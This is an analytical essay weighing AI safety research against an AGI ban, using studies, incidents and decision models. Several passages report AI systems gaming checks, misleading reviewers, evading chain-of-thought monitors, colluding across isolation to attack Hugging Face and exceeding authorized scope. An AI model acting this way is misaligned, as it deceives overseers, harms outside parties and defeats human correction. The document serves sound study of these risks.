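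A smaller experiment is more relevant to bootstrapping. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one raised the early version's score on the audit to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for a weaker system aligning a stronger one, but the gap in capability was small, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

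A monitor caught automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. No cheating method became a reported result. But the monitor relied on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the model caught in copies of itself.

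These experiments are good evidence that research can reduce known, measurable failings, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent the failure MIRI fears. A model that stops lying in tests may have become more honest, or it may have become better at predicting what testers want. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that automated researchers can't work on a failing that is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Some failings may appear only after days of independent work, and studying those will be slow, so alignment could keep improving and still fall behind capability.

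### Reasoning that became harder to read

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to search this "chain of thought" for signs of bad behaviour. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it admitted in its documentation to a "substantial decrease" in how well this monitoring worked compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors, though mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It had seen no evidence that they were hiding reasoning inside ordinary text. It also found Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

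The news site Forkast reported that a measure called chain-of-thought controllability rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra, and described this as an improvement. If the measure reflects how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request, the rise is bad for monitoring, because a model that can control what it writes can leave out what the monitor is looking for.

Astra apparently behaved better than Sol but was harder to check. This makes its better behavior less reassuring, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to tell whether it behaves well for the right reasons.

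Part of the concern is Astra's design, a "looped" transformer that can pass information through the same layers several times and so do more of its reasoning without producing text. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the chief scientist of the company that made Astra to lead work on an industry standard.

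The change also affects DeepMind's plan. Shah and colleagues had set aside the danger that a system's goals might drift as it reasons and learns, because AI was still poor at picking up new skills on the spot, an ability the ARC-AGI puzzles test, and because existing designs could do little step-by-step reasoning internally. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original set. Looped designs also allow more internal reasoning. Both reasons for postponing the problem had thus weakened within eighteen months, though neither development shows that goals do drift.

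### Hugging Face and GPT-6.1 Astra

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* in August. The investigation found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

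That motive is petty and does not suggest a plan to overthrow humanity, but the incident fits MIRI's argument uncomfortably well. The agents pursued a modest goal persistently and harmed an outside company in the process. Oversight also failed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Investigators could reconstruct what had happened, but a more capable group of agents might have left them less evidence.

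Testing worked better in September, when OpenAI found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had access. The company shelved the planned October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. But OpenAI had described the previous Astra as better behaved than Sol, so good results for one model did not guarantee good results for the next.

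These cases involve systems that people could still catch, study and retrain. An AGI would probably be better at recognizing tests, work longer without supervision, and have more to gain from a successful deception, so methods that work on today's models might stop working. Today's failures might not carry over either, since better training could end attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But if such attacks stopped, outsiders could not tell from that alone whether the systems had better goals or had become better at hiding bad ones.

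### What AI researchers estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in October 2023. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. One group estimated the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability of human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

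The outcome in the second question is only one way the outcome in the first could happen, so it can't be more probable. The difference in answers probably reflects the wording and who happened to get each version, and it suggests that few respondents had a settled figure in mind. The answers also predate all the 2025 and 2026 experiments and incidents described above.

Individual experts are no more consistent. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, calling a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years reasonable, but also saying that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, put the probability between 10% and 90%. Yampolskiy cites the researcher Tobias Baumann, who put the chance of successful alignment at about 90% but lowered it to 80% out of respect for people who disagreed.

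These figures measure different things. Grace's respondents were estimating F, which already includes the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI, while Baumann was estimating something closer to s. MIRI's figure of more than 90% assumes that governments fail to act. A funder would need to know how far another year of research, or another billion dollars, would raise s, and none of these figures is an estimate of that.

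## How safety research could raise the risk

In the arithmetic so far, we assumed that safety research either raises s, the chance of an acceptable outcome if somebody builds AGI, or has no effect on it. But the research could also do harm, by delaying accidents until AI is powerful enough to cause large ones, or by bringing AGI closer. If the harm were large enough, even people who expect a ban to fail would have no reason to fund the research.

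### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she fell now, she would break a few bones. The chalk would help her get higher but wouldn't stop her from falling eventually, and a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be irresponsible to give it to her.

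Safety measures may do for AI what the chalk does for the climber. The argument has four premises:

1. **Certain failure:** an AI safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. **Comparison:** with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. **Common decency:** nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

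It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the attack on Hugging Face doesn't count. The second and third premises concern expectations, so they allow for luck, such as the climber landing on a pillow, but the first still states a certainty.

The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilizing a scalpel doesn't make later scalpels more dangerous. Maintenance checklists may have helped airlines fly larger planes, which kill more people when they crash, but the benefits of air travel easily outweigh those deaths. Cappelen and colleagues would worry more about a vehicle that carried millions of people at once.

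### How likely a later failure has to be

The first premise sounds like the easiest to reject, but the argument can do without it. Suppose that an early failure costs 1 unit and a later one costs 10. Without the safety measure, the early failure happens and the cost is 1. With it, there is no early failure but some chance of the later one, and the expected cost is 10 times that chance. The measure therefore helps only if it brings the chance of any failure below 10%. The threshold depends on how much worse the later failure would be:

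| Cost of the later failure, if the early one costs 1 | The measure helps only if the chance of a later failure is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 800,000 | 0.000125% |

The last row compares 10,000 deaths with the deaths of all eight billion people alive. By that comparison, even someone who thought safety measures had a 99% chance of working forever would have to reject them.

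Cappelen and colleagues use the name "optimism" for the reply that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They see three difficulties:

- **Bottlenecking:** every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power, and these can only become so reliable.
- **Perfection barrier:** each gain in reliability is harder than the last, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Doing damage takes no such precision.
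- **Equilibrium fluctuation:** powerful AI could help with safety, but even if its power to protect and its power to harm were evenly matched on average, harm would sometimes be ahead, and a short lead might be enough for a disaster.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will make AI perfectly safe, but they don't make failure certain. Small risks add up to near certainty only if they don't shrink fast enough. To use invented figures, suppose the first dangerous generation of AI has a 10% chance of failing, and each later generation has a tenth of the risk of the one before. The chance that any generation ever fails is then about 11%, however many there are. This is still slightly too high for the second row of the table.

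Developers may not let the risk shrink like that. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues argue that safe AI is not a stable state, because researchers who have a safe system will try to make it more powerful. If giving up a little control would make the system much more powerful, somebody will be tempted to do it.

In a reply to *AI Survival Stories* that also bears on the first premise, Rory Svarc of Arb Research claimed that the paper had not shown that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues considered a period of thousands of years in their answer. Failure is more plausible over such a long period, but a measure that delayed it by even a few centuries would still protect many generations.

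### Whether an early failure ends the climb

The calculation above implicitly assumes that nothing worse happens after the early failure. This is reasonable for the climber, who will go home with broken bones, but AI developers might try again after an early failure.

Suppose the early failure does 1 unit of harm and the later one does 10. Let r be the chance of the later failure if the early one has already happened, and q its chance if a safety measure prevents the early one. The expected harm is 1 + 10r without the measure and 10q with it, so the measure makes things worse only if q exceeds r by more than ten percentage points. For that to happen, the early disaster would have to reduce the chance of the later one by over ten points more than the measure does. If the later failure is extinction, the harm from the early one hardly matters by comparison, and the question becomes whether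 the measure or the disaster would do more to prevent extinction.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this under "holism", their name for replies that look beyond the first failure. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Obviously you should save it, even though that makes the first successful attack larger. Here r and q are equal. They answer that AI is different, because nobody can be sure that the largest disaster is coming, and losing the village might make the town more careful. This is fair, but it makes their argument depend on a forecast of the political response to an accident.

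Holism has two other forms. The first is that AI brings benefits in the meantime. If the years between the early and the later failure were worth 3 units, the measure in the tenfold case would help as long as the chance of the later failure stayed below 40%. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble, since AI could bring horrors as well as cures in those years. The second form is that a more serious failure teaches people more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make a single climb worse, they make every climb worse. That doesn't follow if, as the objection goes, what people learn from one climb changes the next.

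The early accident matters most if it would have led to a ban. *AI Survival Stories* describes an AI system that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody intervenes, and companies go on to build a system that gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The disturbing implication is that an accident that made prevention more likely could save more lives in expectation than it took. With s at 0.6, raising p, the chance that prevention succeeds, by one percentage point cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 points. In a world of eight billion people, that averts 32 million expected deaths, many more than the population of a small city.

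Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and it certainly saves the people who would have died in it. They propose "accident leveraging", working to ensure that an accident or a near accident leads to a ban. The proposal is stronger for near accidents, because a technology that stops an AI from destroying a city could also provide evidence that the AI tried to. They are less convincing when they suggest that supporters of leveraging may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release. Part of their reasoning is that liability prevents fewer accidents, which is a strange reason to prefer it when the technology might kill everyone.

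The climber argument is also weaker for systems that can already cause extinction. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that if a fall from 50 feet is fatal, a fall from 100 feet is no worse, though they add that AI might do worse things than kill us. If extinction is the worst outcome, postponing it is a gain. The argument therefore applies mainly to safety measures for systems still too weak to kill everyone, which include nearly all the systems researchers can work on today.

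### Softening the fall

People who pursue mitigation expect AI to fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread, only if it encourages faster development. For larger disasters, they raise the same three difficulties and add that mitigation might spread out the possible times of failure. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 5 causes 25 units of damage, but an even chance of failure in year 2 or year 8 gives an average of 34, although the average date is the same. The arithmetic is right, but they give little reason to expect mitigation to spread failures out rather than bring them closer together.

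Cappelen and colleagues also consider fixing handles to the rock. Handles make a fall less likely, and a climber who slips can grab one on the way down. They allow that climbing with handles could be a great idea even if it takes the climber higher. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because much oversight resembles handles more than chalk. A monitor that detects a misbehaving model can prevent some failures and stop others early.

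### When safer AI arrives sooner

Safety research can also do harm without postponing any accidents. AI that behaves well is easier to sell and to trust. If it attracts more money, companies may build AGI sooner, and if it calms voters, legislators may lose interest in a ban.

In the earlier illustration, with p at 0.5 and s at 0.6, raising s to 0.65 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 17.5%. But if the same research lowers p to about 0.43, the chance of catastrophe is back at 20%. A five-point gain in s therefore stops helping once it costs more than about 7 points of p. In general, a gain of Δs breaks even when the loss of p is

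Δp = (1 − p) × Δs / (1 − s − Δs)

The next table applies this to a five-point gain in s from different starting points, all invented.

| p | s | Loss of p that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 11.4 points |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 7.1 points |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 points |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 points |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 points |

People who expect a ban to succeed and alignment to fail have the most reason to worry about research that makes AGI seem safer. On the bottom row's estimates, such research would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of a ban by even one percentage point. In the top row, where a ban is already unlikely, safety research can lower that chance a lot and still be worthwhile.

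A developer's tolerance for risk can make the problem worse. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so a company may accept a much higher risk than the public would. Suppose it will release a system once it puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%, and research cuts that chance from 8% to 4%. The research makes the system safer, but it also leads the company to release it, so the public faces a 4% risk from a system that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory.

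This example works only if the company would otherwise have waited, and companies sometimes do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a safety failing, so whoever fixes that failing will bring its release closer. An earlier release is welcome if the fix makes the model reliable, but the fix might only improve its test results, and then releasing it would be dangerous.

### Training from human feedback

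The best historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Nielsen (2025) recounts in *ASI existential risk* how Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to welcome it, and ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. Its success helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence.

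Many people in the field debated Christiano's 2023 essay on the technique's impact. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, concluded from the debate that alignment techniques will speed up AGI, because they keep increasingly powerful systems acceptable to customers and governments. He acknowledges that they also reduce the danger of losing control, at least in the short term.

The story shows that safety research can speed up AI, but not by how much. Companies had commercial reasons to make chatbots polite, so somebody would probably have developed RLHF or a substitute before long. ChatGPT also started much of the public debate about whether AI might destroy humanity, as Cappelen and colleagues note. Legislators might not be proposing bans today without that debate. RLHF may therefore have lowered p by attracting investment but also raised it by drawing public attention to the risk,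 and nobody has worked out which effect was larger.

RLHF is also unusually commercial for safety research, because it directly improved a product. Research showing that a model lies under pressure has no such appeal to customers.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

If most safety research were capability research under another name, a gain in s would routinely lower p. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how closely safety scores follow general ability. They combined twelve ability tests into one capability score, using a statistical method that finds the single dimension along which models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse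 on safety.

| Test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
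| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The first four safety tests are therefore hard to distinguish from ability tests, and a company could improve its scores on them by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

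Their results show that capability raises some safety scores, not that safety research raises capability. But they are a good reason to distrust labels, because a grant for "alignment" may pay for a more capable model if the researchers judge their success by MT-Bench. Ren and colleagues make a similar complaint about scalable oversight, the field that includes the amplified oversight in DeepMind's plan. Researchers in this field often test their methods on difficult question-answering sets, and many of the methods are general ways of getting more answers right.

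The bottom two rows show the opposite pattern. More capable models were more inclined to flatter users, so a researcher who reduces flattery is unlikely to be measuring capability by accident. The failings in these rows are also closer to what worries people about AGI than ignorance of common misconceptions is.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer results are mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long tasks at a computer, found that more capable models generally behaved more safely. Its comparison leaves out attempts the agents failed to carry out, and open-weight models still acted on assumptions they hadn't checked. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models from the same organization and found that the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. It averaged −0.14 for tests of misalignment and 0.26 for resistance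 to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. Models of similar ability from different organizations also differed in safety, which suggests that developers can make a model safer without making it more capable.

That evidence is thin, since only six organizations had four or more models to compare. In one analysis, the correlation between capability and safety weakened from −0.45 to −0.16 as the panel grew from 21 models to 40. None of these studies measures how much sooner AGI will arrive because of safety research, which is a required input to the break-even formula.

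Some methods can serve either purpose. With a different score to aim for, a system like Anthropic's automated alignment researchers could work on capabilities.

### Obedient systems and dangerous users

Nielsen's main objection would hold even if alignment worked. A system that does what its users want will also do what dangerous users want. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that could kill most of humanity. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo, recruited more than 10,000 people in Japan, some with scientific training. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons, and killed dozens of people.

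A developer can train its model to refuse such requests, but Nielsen expects armies and some open-source groups to want models with fewer limits. Removing the limits may also be cheap. In a 2023 study he cites, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones, because people can agree on what it means for a model to understand the world but not on what it should refuse to tell them.

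The deeper worry is Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. In Nielsen's version, there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. If one exists, superintelligence could help people find it much sooner, even if the system stayed under control.

Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to improve their products. He thinks extra effort would nearly always do more good in areas the market neglects, such as better governance, defences outside the AI companies, or a pause. He says many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

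Nielsen is right that alignment isn't enough, but this only limits how far alignment can raise s. An unaligned superintelligence could find the same recipes and might use them. For alignment work to be harmful, it must also speed up superintelligence, which is in tension with the idea that the market supplies plenty of it. If a company would hire somebody else to do the same work, then a researcher who takes or refuses the job changes the pace of AI very little. Nielsen's argument is therefore a better reason to think that an extra alignment researcher does little good than that she does much harm.

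Steven Byrnes offered another reply, that if the first superintelligence takes control of everything, its goals will decide the future, so alignment is what matters. Nielsen answered that the focus on alignment has probably brought such a takeover closer in time, but he also thinks it has made one less likely. By his own account, alignment work has reduced one of the main dangers, and whether it has done harm overall depends on how the two effects compare. He calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

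### Which research the objections reach

A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that the argument by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne overlooks the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky now propose, which is to stop developing AI. The commenter is right that the argument doesn't address this measure. A halt doesn't let AI become more powerful, so the argument can't count against it. Cappelen and colleagues even suggest that their conclusion might support a ban on certain kinds of AI research.

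Another reader pointed out that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment method. If they would build AGI just as fast whatever safety researchers did, the research wouldn't change p. But people who hope that fear of AI will lead to a ban can't use this reply, because they have to accept that reassurance from safety research could prevent one.

Research can also raise p by showing that AI is dangerous. For example, the AI Security Institute warned Burnham a day before he promised to seek an international agreement. If research in the earlier illustration raised s by five percentage points and p by two, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 20% to 16.8%.

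The objections therefore apply to some kinds of research much more than others. Nobody has measured these effects, so the entries below are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Kind of research | Postpones failure until AI is more powerful | Brings AGI or its release closer | Helps dangerous users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to do what people want | Yes | Yes, because it improves the product | Yes, unless the model reliably refuses them |
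| Amplified oversight | Yes | Yes, if it makes models more accurate | Yes, in the same way |
| Monitoring and restricting models | Yes, but it also limits the damage | Yes, because companies can use models they don't trust | No, and it can catch them |
| Testing for dangerous behaviour | Only if developers fix what they find and carry on | Depends on whether the results reassure or alarm people | Hardly |
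| Theory about much more capable systems | Not until somebody can apply it | Probably little, since it doesn't improve current products | Possibly, if it works for any user's goals |
| Defences outside AI companies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | Only if they encourage faster development | Hardly | No, and they protect people from them |

Testing is the hardest to classify because it can lower or raise the risk. A failed test may delay a release or persuade a minister to act, but a pass may speed up the release. If the model passed because it recognized the test, the public will be trusting a system that nobody has shown to be safe.

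## What a delay costs and what it buys

A delay gives researchers more time to make AGI safe, but it also makes people wait longer for whatever good AGI would do. If AGI never arrives, they lose all of it. The case against prevention rests mostly on these losses and on what governments would have to do to enforce a ban.

### The benefits people would forgo

In their plan for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues admit that safety would be easy if it were the only goal, because AGI can't harm anyone if nobody builds it. They reject leaving AGI unbuilt because it would give up "massive benefits", and they think anyone who wants to do that needs strong evidence.

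They expect many of the benefits to come from faster research. By one estimate they cite, each dollar spent on research and development returns at least $4 to society, and possibly more than $20. They also cite Stuart Russell's scenario in which AGI gives everyone on Earth a living standard considered respectable in a rich country. For that, world output would have to rise tenfold, a gain worth about $13,500 trillion today at a discount rate of 5% a year.

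That sum is enormous, but a short delay loses only a fairly small part of it. At a 5% discount rate, each year of waiting loses about 5% of the gain, while a catastrophe loses all of it. When s, the chance of an acceptable outcome once somebody builds AGI, is 0.6, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises s to a little over 0.63.

Some of the benefits may not need AGI. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that world output in 2100 would be 56% higher if every child learned basic skills. But that estimate measures the value of good schooling, and they also cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, already helped people with maths problems.

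Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has the same difficulty in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which Persuasion published in July 2026 as a reply to Miotti. More than a million people die in car accidents every year, and Kaplan thinks self-driving vehicles could cut that number by 80% to 90%. But self-driving cars don't need superintelligence, and even the strict treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow them. Kaplan's other example, using AI to design vaccines against new viruses, is harder to answer, because a more capable system would probably design better vaccines. Supporters of a ban therefore have to accept some extra pandemic risk while it lasts.

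### The price in liberty

Kaplan also objects that no test separates research on superintelligence from other advanced AI research, so a government would have to stop all of it and take today's best systems off the market. Satellites can't show what a data centre is for either, since the same machines can stream films or process shopping orders. The draft treaty would set numerical limits to deal with the first problem and send inspectors into data centres to deal with the second. That might work, but the state would have to know what people are computing.

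At first, a ban would mainly constrain companies, because the draft exempts anyone with 16 H100 chips or fewer. But as algorithms improved, governments would have to lower that limit to keep the same margin of safety. If the trend described earlier continued, the limit would fall to less than one chip after three years and to about a fifteenth of a chip after five, which is roughly the power of a good gaming computer. A long ban might therefore eventually constrain anyone who owns a computer. Governments could slow the trend by restricting research on algorithms, but that would limit what people may study and publish.

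In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. If governments exempted national security, AI development might move to armies, with less public oversight. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent by habit. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait, each new group may find its own reasons for another delay. This risk is greatest under a tightly enforced global ban, because nobody could continue the work elsewhere.

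### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), an earlier essay by the same philosopher, makes the strongest argument for accepting these losses, though it begins with what looks like an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could simulate human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives per second.

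But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the potential, while extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore put safety far ahead of speed.

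This conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, our obligations are to people who are alive now or will be born anyway, and extinction is bad because of what it does to them. These people could also lose a great deal by waiting, since many would die before the benefits arrived. Bostrom thought someone who holds this view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age.

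### How long to wait

A simple model shows how much the choice of view matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s starts at 0.6 and that research halves the remaining risk every ten years. After t years,

s(t) = 1 − 0.4 × 2^(−t/10)

Let h be the yearly loss from waiting. The best launch date is the t that maximises s(t) × e^(−ht). Waiting is worthwhile as long as s is growing by a larger percentage each year than h. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, uses essentially the same rule. Setting the derivative to zero gives

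t = (10 / ln 2) × ln[0.4 × (h + 0.0693) / h]

where 0.0693 is ln 2 divided by 10.

For someone who cares about all future generations, h is mainly the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity in a given year. If that chance is 0.1%, the best delay is about 48 years. For someone who cares only about people alive today, h is roughly the share of them who die each year before the benefits arrive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is nearly 0.8% of the world's population. Rounding up to 1% gives a best delay of about 17 years.

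These two people would also accept very different risks. The chance of catastrophe is still about 13% after 17 years and falls to 1.4% after 48. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

The speed of research matters too:

| Time research takes to halve the risk | Best delay if h = 0.1% | Best delay if h = 1% |
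|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 29 years | 13 years |
| 10 years | 48 years | 17 years |
| 30 years | 98 years | 12 years |
| 50 years | 129 years | None |
| Research never reduces it | None | None |

If nobody does safety research, s stays at 0.6 and waiting only adds to the losses. A government might still use the time to strengthen other defences, but without safety research a temporary stop loses most of its purpose. The research also needs the time that a stop provides. With these numbers, it raises s to only 0.65 if somebody launches AGI in two years, but to 0.88 if everyone waits 17 years.

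A ban may collapse before it reaches the model's optimal length. At the 3% yearly chance of collapse used earlier, it has about a 60% chance of surviving 17 years and a 23% chance of surviving 48. But a ban that collapses early can still do a lot of good, because the first decade of research raises s by 20 percentage points and the second by 10.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and argues for much less delay. He argues that people who compare superintelligence to Russian roulette forget that everyone alive is already going to die. He prefers to compare humanity to a heart patient who might die in surgery but will die of her disease without it.

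He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below about 33%, so the 97% figure comes mostly from the assumption about how much medicine would improve.

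Bostrom then lets people wait while research reduces the risk. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

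Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If research cuts it by 10% a year, the best delay under the formula is about nine years. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is four years. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best, because too many people would die waiting for a small improvement. Bostrom finds that delays of more than a few years are best only when the initial risk is very high and research is neither very fast nor very slow.

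The interests of the living also conflict. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while healthy young people have time to wait. If researchers found a way to slow ageing without AGI, everyone could wait much longer.

Bostrom's formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1/40 a year gives the right average remaining life, 40 years, but implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay under the formula is about eight months. With a death rate of 1% a year, which is closer to the truth for the next decade or so, it is more than eight years.

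The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom claims less than that. He warns in the online version that he has left out other important factors, and in the paper's LessWrong discussion, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. Someone who also cares about future generations can accept Bostrom's mathematics and still want to wait for decades.

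### Research without new frontier models

Both models so far assume that researchers can make steady progress while they wait. In a more detailed version, Bostrom doubts this, because researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore thinks the best time for a pause would be after somebody has built AGI but before anyone deploys it widely, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause of months or a few years would usually be enough.

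A serious objection to a ban that stops development before AGI is that researchers can't study failings that appear only in systems nobody has built. Some research doesn't need new frontier models, though. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, for example, worked on small open models, which people could keep using under the draft treaty.

Suppose that work on existing models can remove only half of the original risk, so that s cannot exceed 0.8. The best delay then falls from 17 to 10 years if h is 1%, and from 48 to 41 years if h is 0.1%. Even after a 41-year delay, there would be a 21% chance of catastrophe. To reduce that further, people would need a second pause with a finished AGI in the laboratory.

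That second pause would have its own dangers. The burst of progress he expects requires researchers to contain the system while they study it, and MIRI's researchers would say that a capable enough system might escape or deceive the people studying it first. Bostrom's plan also requires rivals to hold back when they are closest to winning. "Swift to harbor" is good advice only if developers can pause once they have built the system.

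Bostrom also considers letting the length of the pause depend on safety tests, so that people launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the expected outcome, which is a good reason to prefer a moratorium with conditions to one with a fixed end date. But he assumes that the chance of failing a test equals the true risk, which would not hold for a system that recognized when it was being tested.

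### Faster progress after a pause

A pause may also lead to a huge advance as soon as it ends, if chips and algorithms keep improving while governments stop people from training new models. People in the field call the unused potential that builds up during the pause an "overhang". Bostrom warns that the jump could be riskier than steady progress, because society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between.

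At the rate given earlier, algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. After a five-year pause, a company could train a model on the same chips and get the equivalent of 243 times as much computation (3^5). This would undermine DeepMind's safety plan, which assumes that the inputs rise gradually. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from near-random guessing to over 90% on a task in one step. The two they describe came after training computation rose roughly tenfold or more, so a 243-fold increase can't be expected to go smoothly.

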